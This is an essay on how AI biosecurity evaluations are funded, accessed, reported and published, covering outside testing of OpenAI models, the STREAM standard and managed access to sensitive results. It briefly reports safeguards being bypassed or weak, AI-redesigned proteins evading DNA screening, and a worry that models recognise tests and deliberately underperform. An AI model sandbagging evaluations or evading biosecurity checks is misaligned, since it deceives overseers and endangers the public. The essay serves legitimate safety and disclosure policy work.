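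The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for proposals on biosecurity, suggested six topics, including how well models could assist misuse and how to remove hazardous knowledge from them. Projects could last up to a year and cost up to $600,000. Active Site's trial exceeded both limits. Such restrictions favour benchmarks and small uplift studies, whatever the funder thinks of large trials.

The call was fairly demanding about hazards. Applicants had to explain how they would store sensitive data, who could access it, and how they would handle security-sensitive findings, especially unexpected ones. They also had to favour open release unless they could justify restrictions, and to plan for feedback from the wider research community. The requirements for security and openness conflict when a test is dangerous, but applicants had to address this before they received any money. With an applicant's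 permission, the fund could pass a strong proposal to other funders, which is a good reason to keep sensitive details out of the proposal.

The fund described itself as independent of its funders and said that criticism of them would not rule out a grant. An outside organisation, Meridian, ran the fund at the time. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. Researchers who want a grant from the fund for work that criticises the Forum's members must now apply to the Forum.

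Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $100 million on biosecurity in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May, sought evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". One example was a study of whether AI models can help experts, rather than novices, with dangerous new work. Such a study could be very valuable, but it could also produce some of the most hazardous findings in the field. The public call set no conditions on information hazards, security or publication. Coefficient Giving may add them later, because it asks for only 500 words at first and then investigates promising projects for a month or two. But it would be better to tell applicants at the start what to leave out of those 500 words.

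Public grants can have the opposite problem, because they carry many conditions that suit ordinary research. DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* is a template the UK's science and technology department uses for AI alignment research, not biology. Researchers own their results and must have procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice. The government also receives a permanent licence to reproduce, publish and sublicense what the researchers produce to support other projects. This licence is sensible for most science, but in a biology evaluation it could let the government distribute an answer key that the researchers had decided to withhold, so a grant for such work would need different terms.

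Funders of laboratory biology have more experience including biosafety and biosecurity reviews in their funding decisions, and some of them compared their approaches at a meeting convened by NTI. A funder of AI tests could also include such reviews, and make part of the grant depend on a plan for handling the transcripts, the answer keys and any altered model.

### Who gets access to the models?

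Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. This gives companies an influence over testing that philanthropic funders can't gain by spending more.

OpenAI has published more about its arrangements with outside evaluators than most companies. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI by default gives them models that are public or ready for release, and deeper access when it considers this necessary. For GPT-5, evaluators working on biology and cybersecurity tested versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results with outside evaluators and let some of them read the model's reasoning.

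SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes one of the best documented cases, from 2026. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters and supplied a version of the model that had not learned to refuse requests. OpenAI also suggested ways to draw out the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose the methods and published its own report. After OpenAI released the model to a limited group, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that they refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. An evaluator can therefore publish an unflattering result about a company that gave it privileged access.

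That case depended on OpenAI's cooperation. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies by developer, that companies often define the scope of the tests, and that nothing requires them to act on what evaluators find. A company that sets the scope can have its model tested thoroughly on the questions where it expects to do well. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when that is.

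It can even be hard to find out who did the testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes and three private evaluators, including METR. Another company confirmed that it used outside organisations but preferred not to name them. Outsiders therefore can't ask those evaluators what access they had or whether they agreed with the company's conclusions.

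Companies have good reasons for some limits on outside testing. A model without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked, and an unreleased model is a trade secret. Outside evaluators also make security mistakes. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a badly configured test environment had let models reach the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations. Some tests also need computing infrastructure that few outsiders have. OpenAI itself tested whether a malicious person could retrain its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to make it more dangerous, and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. It then published which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

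Other companies could easily copy this last step. A company that must respond publicly to each recommendation can still reject it, but has to explain why.

### Who can stop a report?

OpenAI's evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published allow evaluators to use their work for research only if they submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, and it cites reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after such checks. But the excerpts do not limit the review to those two purposes or set a deadline for OpenAI's answer.

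The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date, along with any work based on those outputs. Once OpenAI releases a model, results from the public version fall outside this part of the definition. Results from a version without safeguards, which is never released, could stay confidential long after that. In biology, those results are often the most informative because they show what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then newer models will probably have replaced the one in the report.

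SecureBio's own rules are hard to reconcile with these terms. Developers see its reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio gives them "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". OpenAI calls its excerpts illustrative, so SecureBio may have negotiated better terms. It may also be relying on OpenAI not to use all its rights, which would be much weaker protection.

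People who test safeguards for a reward can have even less freedom. OpenAI's 2026 bounty for finding weaknesses in its biology safeguards puts all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk*. Keeping a working attack secret makes sense, but it is harder to justify hiding the fact that a safeguard failed or how long the company took to fix it.

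Evaluators also withhold information from companies. SecureBio keeps some test questions entirely private and doesn't give firms the solutions to its other private tasks. It reports only summary scores, so that developers cannot train a model to pass. It can also decline to run a test if the protections against misuse are inadequate.

Payment creates a subtler pressure. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, whatever their results, and some decline. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. The field would probably struggle to grow without it. SecureBio accepts payment for some assessments but not others, and discloses which. Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure, because the evaluator still needs the company's permission to test its next model.

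### Guaranteed access, pooled money and publication rights

Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. The main proposals for changing this address different powers that funders and AI companies have over the tests, so none would be enough alone.

SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or uses. It also wants developers that submit their models for testing and address the risks to receive some protection from lawsuits. These measures would improve access and give companies a reason to act on the findings. But a company could earn legal protection with an easy test unless someone else chose the evaluator and the scope. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and award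 a seal of approval. A company that expected to fail could stay out unless the law required audits.

Pooled funding would weaken the financial link between an evaluator and the company it is testing. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the initial money. The article reasonably argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support regular testing. But companies share interests, such as avoiding regulation, and a fund started by their own industry body would not remove those interests. The AI Safety Fund lost its outside administrator within a few years, so a new fund would need independent management that could survive the closure of one contractor. Even a well-run fund could not require companies to submit their models for testing.

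Agreeing on publication rights in advance would be the easiest change, and it would address the influence that is hardest to observe. Under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes SecureBio, evaluators control their own analysis and disclose their funding and any gaps in their access. Contracts could build on this by listing the only grounds on which a company may object, such as trade secrets, factual errors and information hazards, and by setting a deadline for objections of perhaps 30 days. If the two sides disagreed about a hazard, an expert whom neither employs could decide. Evaluators who remove something could tell readers whether the removal affects the conclusions, as SecureBio does.

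A company could refuse to sign such a contract and look for a more compliant evaluator. But few organisations can test for biological risks, so if the best of them all insisted on the same terms, the company would struggle to find a credible replacement.

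## How much of a test and its results should be published?

An evaluator who has secured the right to publish still has to decide how much to reveal. At the National Academies workshop, co-chair Alex John London distinguished conducting research from disseminating it, and he counted sharing code, blog posts and access to a model as dissemination. Evaluators of an AI system could disclose at least six things: that the test took place, its subject, the score, the method, the questions and answers, and the transcripts. RAND's intermediate outcome, publishing results without the hazardous parts, still requires deciding which of these are hazardous.

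### The test, its subject and the score

Disclosing that a test took place usually does very little harm. A malicious reader learns that someone thought the risk worth testing, which is already widely known. Everyone else can ask for the results and notice if none appear, which makes it harder for a company to run ten tests and report only the best three. But disclosing a test based on classified intelligence may reveal what a government knows, and sometimes a test's title reveals the dangerous idea.

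Naming a test's subject becomes more hazardous as the description becomes more precise. A broad label such as "virology troubleshooting" identifies the general skill being tested, so readers can judge roughly whether it is relevant to a pandemic. Naming the particular step that a model made easier would help scientists assess the threat, but it would also show a malicious reader where to begin. A broad description is normally enough for the public if someone independent knows the precise one.

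Published scores let outsiders follow progress and compare a company's claims with other evidence, but a score means little without a baseline. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The expert baseline is 21.6%, and readers who didn't know that might think 61% was a mediocre result.

SecureBio names the models on its public charts, so anyone can see which score highest. Naming them helps a malicious reader less than it seems to. The 61% comes from a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, and it excludes questions the model refused to answer. It therefore measures what the model knows, and a member of the public would get much less help. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves, so its score is a better guide to the help they could get. The argument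 for withholding a named model's score is stronger for open-weight models, but governments also most need to know about a dangerous model when nobody can withdraw it.

### The method, the questions and the transcripts

Evaluators can safely publish most of their methods, apart from techniques for getting past safeguards. Outsiders need to know how many questions there were, who graded the answers and how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to perform at its best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI had changed an existing benchmark of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with earlier ones unless they knew exactly what had changed. Evaluators can explain such a change fully without helping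 an attacker.

Publishing a test's questions and answers lets outsiders find mistakes in the answer key and run the test on new models. Test authors have made very different choices about whether to do so. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a large set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that anyone can download. They first removed sensitive material, and aimed for questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Any laboratory could then test its models or try methods of removing hazardous knowledge from them. But published questions can end up in training data, and a good score on knowledge that is only close to the dangerous kind may be little evidence that a model is dangerous.

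SecureBio publishes scores on its 2025 Virology Capabilities Test but keeps the questions off the internet, so it could include practical problems that would have been unsuitable for WMDP, whose questions are public. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the questions are fair and the answers correct. Models can still exploit flaws in restricted questions, so SecureBio now also uses a second version that is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, which is some evidence that shortcuts do not explain its score.

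ABC-Bench withholds only the prompt for its most sensitive task. This leaves more of the benchmark open to criticism than a blanket restriction would, but the task where an error would matter most is also the hardest for readers to check.

Evaluators withhold test questions to avoid helping an attacker or to keep the questions out of training data, and they should say which reason applies. Questions that would help an attacker may stay dangerous for decades. If evaluators only want to keep the questions out of training data, they could publish everything once they retire the benchmark. An evaluator who gives both reasons for a whole benchmark may keep hundreds of harmless questions secret because a few are dangerous.

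Researchers can publish a coded summary instead of transcripts, counting how often participants did certain things without reproducing what they wrote. The summary includes only what the researchers thought to count, so a summary of Active Site's conversations could have missed the bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in them.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The computer-based trial of early 2026 shows what readers can learn from aggregate results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which was led by researchers at SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI. Novices in it gained far more from AI than those in Active Site's trial did. The researchers acknowledged that the subject carried an attention hazard and published aggregate results.

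The researchers gave problems from eight benchmarks to novices, whom they defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks. Most did one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

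People in the AI condition could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. The others could search the internet with AI features turned off. The researchers who collected the data had answer keys only for two benchmarks that were already public, and did not see results until they had finished.

The novices' gain in accuracy was 4.16-fold (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were ignoring good advice or asking for it badly. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse.

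That last figure is probably the one most likely to encourage a malicious reader, but it is also the one developers and legislators most need, because it concerns ordinary people who were using the models for hours at a time rather than specialists trying to break them. Publishing it as a single percentage across many models seems a good compromise, because the public learns that the safeguards were weak but not which model had the weakest.

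Readers still need many details to interpret the headline result. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of four benchmarks, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so part of the novices' lead could reflect extra time. The written results come from ten people, regardless of how many questions each answered. The overall ratio of 4.16 is about as large as the biggest gain Zhang and colleagues describe for a single benchmark, roughly fourfold. That is odd for an average, so readers need to know how the researchers combined the benchmarks. For one long task, the researchers gave participants the key published paper, which probably reduced the benefit they could measure. None of these details is dangerous to publish, and together they change how far readers can rely on the result.

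The study also had trouble with open benchmarks, because a few participants found questions from two of the eight, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because few of its questions were easy to find, and asked participants not to look at the answers. The published questions could have spoiled a test of humans using a search engine, whereas the usual worry is that they will leak into a model's training data. Only these two benchmarks had publicly released answers, which also made their results the easiest for outsiders to check.

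### What the STREAM standard requires

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Developers have chosen what to include, and McCaslin and colleagues found that many cards omitted basic information about how the tests worked. Their standard, STREAM, lists what a card should contain. The team included people from SecureBio, METR, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. STREAM is voluntary, but some newer laws require publication. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

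| Part of the report | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability and threat that the test concerns; any results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability; an example question with a response |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions; the scoring method; how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria; who or what graded the answers, and how the grading compared with other graders' |
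| Getting the best performance | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities |
| The model's performance | Representative scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were, how they performed and under what conditions; or why a human comparison was unsuitable, and what replaces it |
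| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what would have proved it wrong, and whether the developer registered this in advance; predictions for the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

Companies can use a three-page template to supply this information, and outsiders can use the same criteria to score a finished card. McCaslin and colleagues also provide example answers for each criterion. They compare the standard with the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, which medical researchers adopted for similar reasons.

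The requirements about interpretation are the most unusual. Developers often work to tight commercial deadlines, and a team that gets its results the day before a launch has little chance to question them. If a card gives the time the team had to review the results, readers can judge whether those results could have influenced the decision to launch.

Some of this information, especially the example question, may be too sensitive to publish. If so, the developer should leave it out of the public card, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. Developers may do this for any item they reasonably think dangerous, even if the standard does not mark it as sensitive. This is better than an exemption because someone outside the company still has to look at the evidence.

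A third party that confirms only that it received a file gives readers very little assurance. It would give much more by confirming that its own experts answered a sample of the questions and agreed with 95% of the key, and this would reveal nothing about the questions. The developer could also publish a harmless example question in the same format as the real ones and ask the third party to confirm that it is typical in difficulty.

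A model card can meet every STREAM requirement and still describe a poor test, because STREAM covers how the test is reported and leaves readers to judge its quality. McCaslin and colleagues also accept that outsiders may be unable to repeat even a thoroughly documented test if it used a private model or private questions.

### Applying STREAM to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, on November 17, 2026, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has 16 pages on biological capabilities. OpenAI sorted the tests by purpose. Some inform its decision on whether a model has reached the "High" level of biological capability, others concern "Critical", the top level in its framework, and the rest are for information only. This partly meets STREAM's first requirement, because readers can see which decision a test was meant to inform.

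Scoring the whole card would require checking every evaluation in those pages against the full list. The four exercises Turner quotes from the card give a mixed picture.

Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI reports the number, type and origin of the test items, which are 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. It also reports that the model answers with a probability. Using unpublished results is a good way to keep the answers out of training data, but it will stop working as the academics publish. Each result makes up nearly 5% of the test, so STREAM's requirement to report uncertainty is especially important.

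EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI considers this relevant because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The benchmark measures accuracy against results the model has not seen, and novelty is graded separately. Accuracy is easy to define, but two competent graders could disagree about whether a method is new, so readers would want to know who graded novelty and how often two graders agreed.

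OpenAI acknowledges that it has no threshold yet for what would count as a concerning result in the simulated laboratory exercise by Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator. This admission satisfies STREAM, which calls for a report to state which results, "if any", would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. But a test without a threshold can't easily change a release decision, even if the company reports it openly.

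The last of the four tested whether the model could suggest new biological threats. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts of the kind a non-specialist might write. They worked in a secure environment, and nobody outside the testing group received the details. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas, but it quoted the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways.

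STREAM's first version does not strictly apply, because this was an open-ended exercise, not a benchmark. OpenAI's choices were still broadly sensible. It disclosed that the exercise had happened, its general subject, the type of model, the style of prompting and the conclusion, but withheld the conversations. An independent check is missing, however. The experts who reached the conclusion had also run the exercise, and if the details stayed within the testing group, no third party could have reviewed them.

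The verdict also rests on two people using minimal prompts. Their test can show what a model offers someone who barely knows what to ask, but a patient expert might get more from it. It is also hard to see why the findings were too dangerous to publish if the model showed little creativity. The model may have repeated known ideas that the experts did not want to highlight. A short statement from an outside reviewer could have confirmed this without naming the ideas.

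OpenAI concluded that both models meet its High threshold for biology and chemistry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, noted that scores had fallen slightly since the previous model on the High-level biology tests but had a small net improvement on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the models deserved the Critical label but was not confident. One of his worries was that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. OpenAI reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. STREAM's 2025 checklist now needs a separate item for this, which it lacks.

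Earlier cards show how much small reporting choices matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports how performance changed with the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single score, which is close to what STREAM means by results under other conditions. It also warns that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures in previous cards. Unless both cards identify the exact versions, someone comparing them could mistake the effect of a model update for a change in the test. A change log helps readers track additions after release, such as the material on a new automated attack tool that OpenAI added to the July card in August.

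Outside evaluators can supply some of what a developer's own report lacks. SecureBio published the dates of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra. It got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. Four days is a short time to interpret a final report, but the preliminary findings had already made a difference. One early version of the model, with the separate filters switched off, had refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark about evading DNA-order screening. OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused them all. (Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout.)

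SecureBio disclosed the weakness publicly on December 2, more than a month after reporting it to OpenAI. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way, reporting them privately and publishing after they are fixed. This worked well here because OpenAI could fix the weakness within days, and the published account now helps other companies check their own models for it.

### The dispute over openness

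Advocates of openness can cite a Cold War precedent, when US officials worried that published physics research would help the Soviet missile programme. Gigi Gronvall told the National Academies workshop that a committee studied the question and in 1982 favoured security through open scientific achievement over security through secrecy, even where nuclear weapons were concerned. Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* described a similarly open culture in computational science, where 98% of published studies share their code so that others can find mistakes and build on the work.

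The argument for openness is stronger when a company tests its own product. McCaslin and colleagues note that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Both companies had evidence that outsiders lacked and money at stake. AI developers' own summaries of their tests are therefore not enough, even if no developer is behaving similarly. Open reporting can also reduce unnecessary alarm, because governments that understand a test's limits are less likely to overreact to its score.

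Defenders benefit from warnings too. If a government learns early that novices are getting better at some kind of laboratory work, it has more time to strengthen checks on DNA orders or prepare its public health laboratories. Gronvall argued more broadly that every restriction on research has drawbacks, and that stopping publication in the United States would not stop people elsewhere from doing the same work.

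The case for restraint rests on biological vulnerabilities being harder to fix than software flaws. A company can repair a chatbot's safeguards in a week, as OpenAI did, but nobody can repair human biology in the same way, and a vaccine may take months or years. A finding about a weak safeguard usually becomes safer to publish after the repair, while a finding about an easier route to a dangerous organism may never become safe. One AI test can produce both kinds of finding, but the openness that works well for software flaws is a poor guide to publishing the second kind.

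Withholding test material also delays attackers when the material is hard to reproduce. Someone else could write similar questions, so withholding the questions alone may only delay an attacker. An answer key that specialists have checked is harder to replace.

Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos suggested asking three questions before releasing a computational model: does it enable harmful capabilities, could people exploit it without specialist knowledge, and could it inform or inspire malicious actors? These questions are useful for AI tests if evaluators ask them separately about each item they might publish. A benchmark's average score might raise slight concern on the third question and none on the others, while its answer key could raise concern on all three. Del Valle wanted a well-resourced global framework modelled on nuclear controls. Such a framework would be much harder to apply to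 text than to nuclear material, because anyone can copy text.

Gronvall accepted that research would ideally be shared only with people who have legitimate purposes, but thought this extremely difficult in practice. If she is right, evaluators must often choose between publishing openly and withholding from everyone, and a mistake in either direction does harm.

Publishers began developing joint strategies on publication and security in the early 2000s. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that journals usually expect authors to release data and code, with exceptions for intellectual property, privacy and biosecurity. Editors often don't accept intellectual property as a sufficient reason to withhold them. They judge biosecurity cases individually and consult several experts when the answer is unclear, but Vinson said that journals "don't really have a good general solution".

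Even this imperfect process has an advantage over system cards, because an editor can ask authors why they withheld something and refuse to publish if the reason is merely commercial. A developer that publishes a card on its own website has no editor to ask whether an omission conceals a danger, a trade secret or an embarrassment. Developers could fix much of this problem by stating the reason for each significant omission.

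I would be surprised to find many people on either side who want to publish every transcript or hide every score.

Most of the disagreement is about the material in between, such as detailed methods and individual questions, and whether publishing more of it would help people check the test more than it would help attackers.

### Who can check a claim when the evidence is withheld?

When evaluators keep an answer key secret, only its writers and the people they choose to show it to can check it. In this field that is a small group. Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote both STREAM and the novice study. SecureBio also produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which the novice study used, and it tests OpenAI's models before release. This doesn't suggest misconduct, and STREAM would probably be a worse standard if people who had never run a test had written it. But a company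 that wanted someone to vouch for a SecureBio result might struggle to find a qualified person with no connection to SecureBio.

A second team can check a claim without seeing the evidence for it by writing its own secret test of the same skill. If two teams with different questions reach similar conclusions, their agreement is some evidence for the claim, though weaker if they consulted the same experts or made the same assumptions about which skills matter. Government institutes are well placed to write the second test because they can draw on specialists who do not work for AI companies.

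Claims of danger and claims of safety also need different kinds of checking. A trusted reviewer may need to see only one convincing demonstration to confirm that a model can do something dangerous, but to confirm that it can't, the reviewer has to know how thoroughly the evaluators searched, including what they tried, for how long and with which version of the model. A developer that withholds its evidence should therefore disclose more about its method when it claims safety than when it reports a danger. OpenAI's exercise on new threats had a reassuring result, so publishing how many hours the two experts spent and how many attempts they made would help readers and do no harm.

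Evaluators can also let people check their work later. Before releasing a score, they could run the questions, answers and raw results through a standard program that produces a short digital fingerprint, and publish only the fingerprint. In practice, this would not reveal the contents. If they released the files five years later, anyone could run the same program and confirm that nothing had changed. This would not show that the answers were right, but it would prevent evaluators from secretly correcting mistakes in the answer key.

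Publishing a date for reconsidering each restriction would also help. If the evaluators have retired the benchmark by then, they would no longer need to keep it out of training data, and they would have to justify withholding each remaining item by the harm it could do.

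## Can evaluators share sensitive findings without making them public?

Gronvall doubted that anyone could, in practice, share research only with people who have legitimate purposes. A team led by Microsoft has since tried to do so through managed access, which means releasing sensitive material only to approved people on stated conditions. In October 2025, *Science* published a study from the team's Paraphrase Project without some of the data and software, which other researchers can get only by applying to a nonprofit. The project tested whether AI tools could help someone get past a safeguard, so the team faced the same choices about its results as people who test chatbots.

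### From a private warning to a published paper

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders missed some AI-redesigned proteins. The software's makers later fixed this weakness with an update.

Greg McKelvey Jr., then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought a copy of the Microsoft team's draft to the workshop. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, he told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The team showed the draft to a few trusted contacts and kept the weakness confidential until a fix was ready, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

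They still had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal, whose company RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, was among those who pressed the question. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. Telling such a person reveals little they could not find out alone. But this rule is based only on ability, so a team that used it would need another way to judge people's intentions.

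Wittmann recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening tools had a first fix within a week or two. That fix dealt with a single example, so the team spent about ten months working confidentially with companies and biosecurity organisations to test many more and improve the software. In July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members, about the weakness and the fix together. Many manufacturers had therefore gone months without knowing about a gap in their checks. But an earlier warning would have given them little to act on, and each additional recipient could have leaked it.

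Deciding what to publish took longer than fixing the software. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted full publication so that others could reproduce the work and build better defences, while some thought the possible consequences were too severe to share anything. In December 2024 the team released a cautious preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), which left out much that later appeared in *Science*.

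*Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since he wanted to stop malicious people from reproducing it. The reviewers wanted some of the withheld details. The team then proposed managed access, and the journal accepted. Valda Vinson, one of the editors involved, had told the National Academies workshop that journals had no good general solution to this problem.

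The published paper contains much more information than the preprint, according to Tessa Alexanian, one of its authors. The authors had reconsidered each item and released those that would add little to what an attacker could already do. Keeping the most sensitive material under managed access probably made it easier to publish the rest.

### How the access system works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs the system. Applicants state who they are, their affiliation and how they intend to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian, who is also the technical lead at IBBIS, says that the committee looks for reasons to refuse people rather than to admit them, so most scientists with a plausible purpose should succeed. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they don't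 have one. IBBIS gives unsuccessful applicants its reasons and invites them to respond if they think the decision is wrong.

Applicants can get different material from each of the three restricted tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the software caught, and the highest contains the code. The sequences and the record are in separate tiers because they are more useful to an attacker together. AI evaluators could likewise share their questions separately from the results, because a set of difficult laboratory questions reveals less without a record of which model answered which question correctly.

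Approved users sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, before they receive anything. If the risks subside, IBBIS can declassify the material. If IBBIS cannot continue, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews permanently, but does not give the amount. This is a sensible precaution, because the AI Safety Fund's outside administrator closed within a few years, and an answer key could stay dangerous for much longer.

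IBBIS, not Microsoft, decides who gets access, which matters because an applicant may want to show that the study is wrong. But IBBIS has close ties to the authors. Its technical lead co-wrote the study, and the authors' project funds IBBIS's work on access through an endowment. A critic whom IBBIS refused could appeal only to IBBIS. There is no sign that IBBIS would treat a critic unfairly, but an appeal to someone with no connection to the study would be better.

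### Who has applied?

Microsoft's accounts of the system do not give the number of applicants, the number the committee has refused or the time a decision takes, and neither do press reports from the time. Microsoft's accounts date from the month the paper appeared, when there were few applications or decisions to count. Alexanian called the system a pilot and hoped that people who failed to get access would explain what had gone wrong. There is good evidence that a leading journal will accept managed access, but almost none about how well this system works.

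IBBIS could settle much of this by publishing an annual table of applications, refusals, typical waiting times and successful appeals. It could also list the general reasons for refusal, such as an unverified identity or an unclear purpose, without naming anyone. The most important number would be how many approved users had reproduced the results or found an error, because *Science* wanted the details to be available for those purposes. If nobody had applied after two years, the material might be less useful than the reviewers thought, or the application form might be putting people off.

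Even a successful applicant can check only part of the study. Nobody made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would be harmful. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said that making and testing them would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule out such experiments.

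### Managed access for biological AI models

The IBBIS system protects the products of one study, but *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a way for any developer of a biological AI model to decide who may use it. NTI published the framework in January 2026 with funding from Sentinel Bio, which had also helped pay for Active Site's trial.

The framework gives each model one of four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be level 1, while one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked by its developers against new laboratory results might be level 4. Developers can then either let people download the whole model or keep it on their own computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API).

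| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

The rules for an API are looser because the developer keeps control of the model and can watch for unusual patterns of use, refuse a request or cut off a user's access. People who download a model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can retrieve it.

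The checks become stricter with each level. At level 2, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At level 3, it might hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and check that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, it also looks at project plans and might contact a colleague who knows about them. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those DNA manufacturers use on their customers.

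An API would be particularly useful to evaluators who have altered a model. Suppose a team retrains a biological AI model to see whether it can recover an ability that its developers tried to exclude. The altered version may deserve a higher risk level than the original. Through an API, other scientists could test the altered model themselves and check the team's claim without receiving a copy. The team would still have to monitor the answers, because users could obtain a dangerous design through the API.

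The weakest part of the framework is how a model gets its risk level. Carter and Butchello would like biosecurity experts to help with the assessment, but they acknowledge that many developers have no access to such experts and would have to rely on general guidance. These developers also want people to use their models, which gives them a reason to choose a low level. A second opinion would help in borderline cases.

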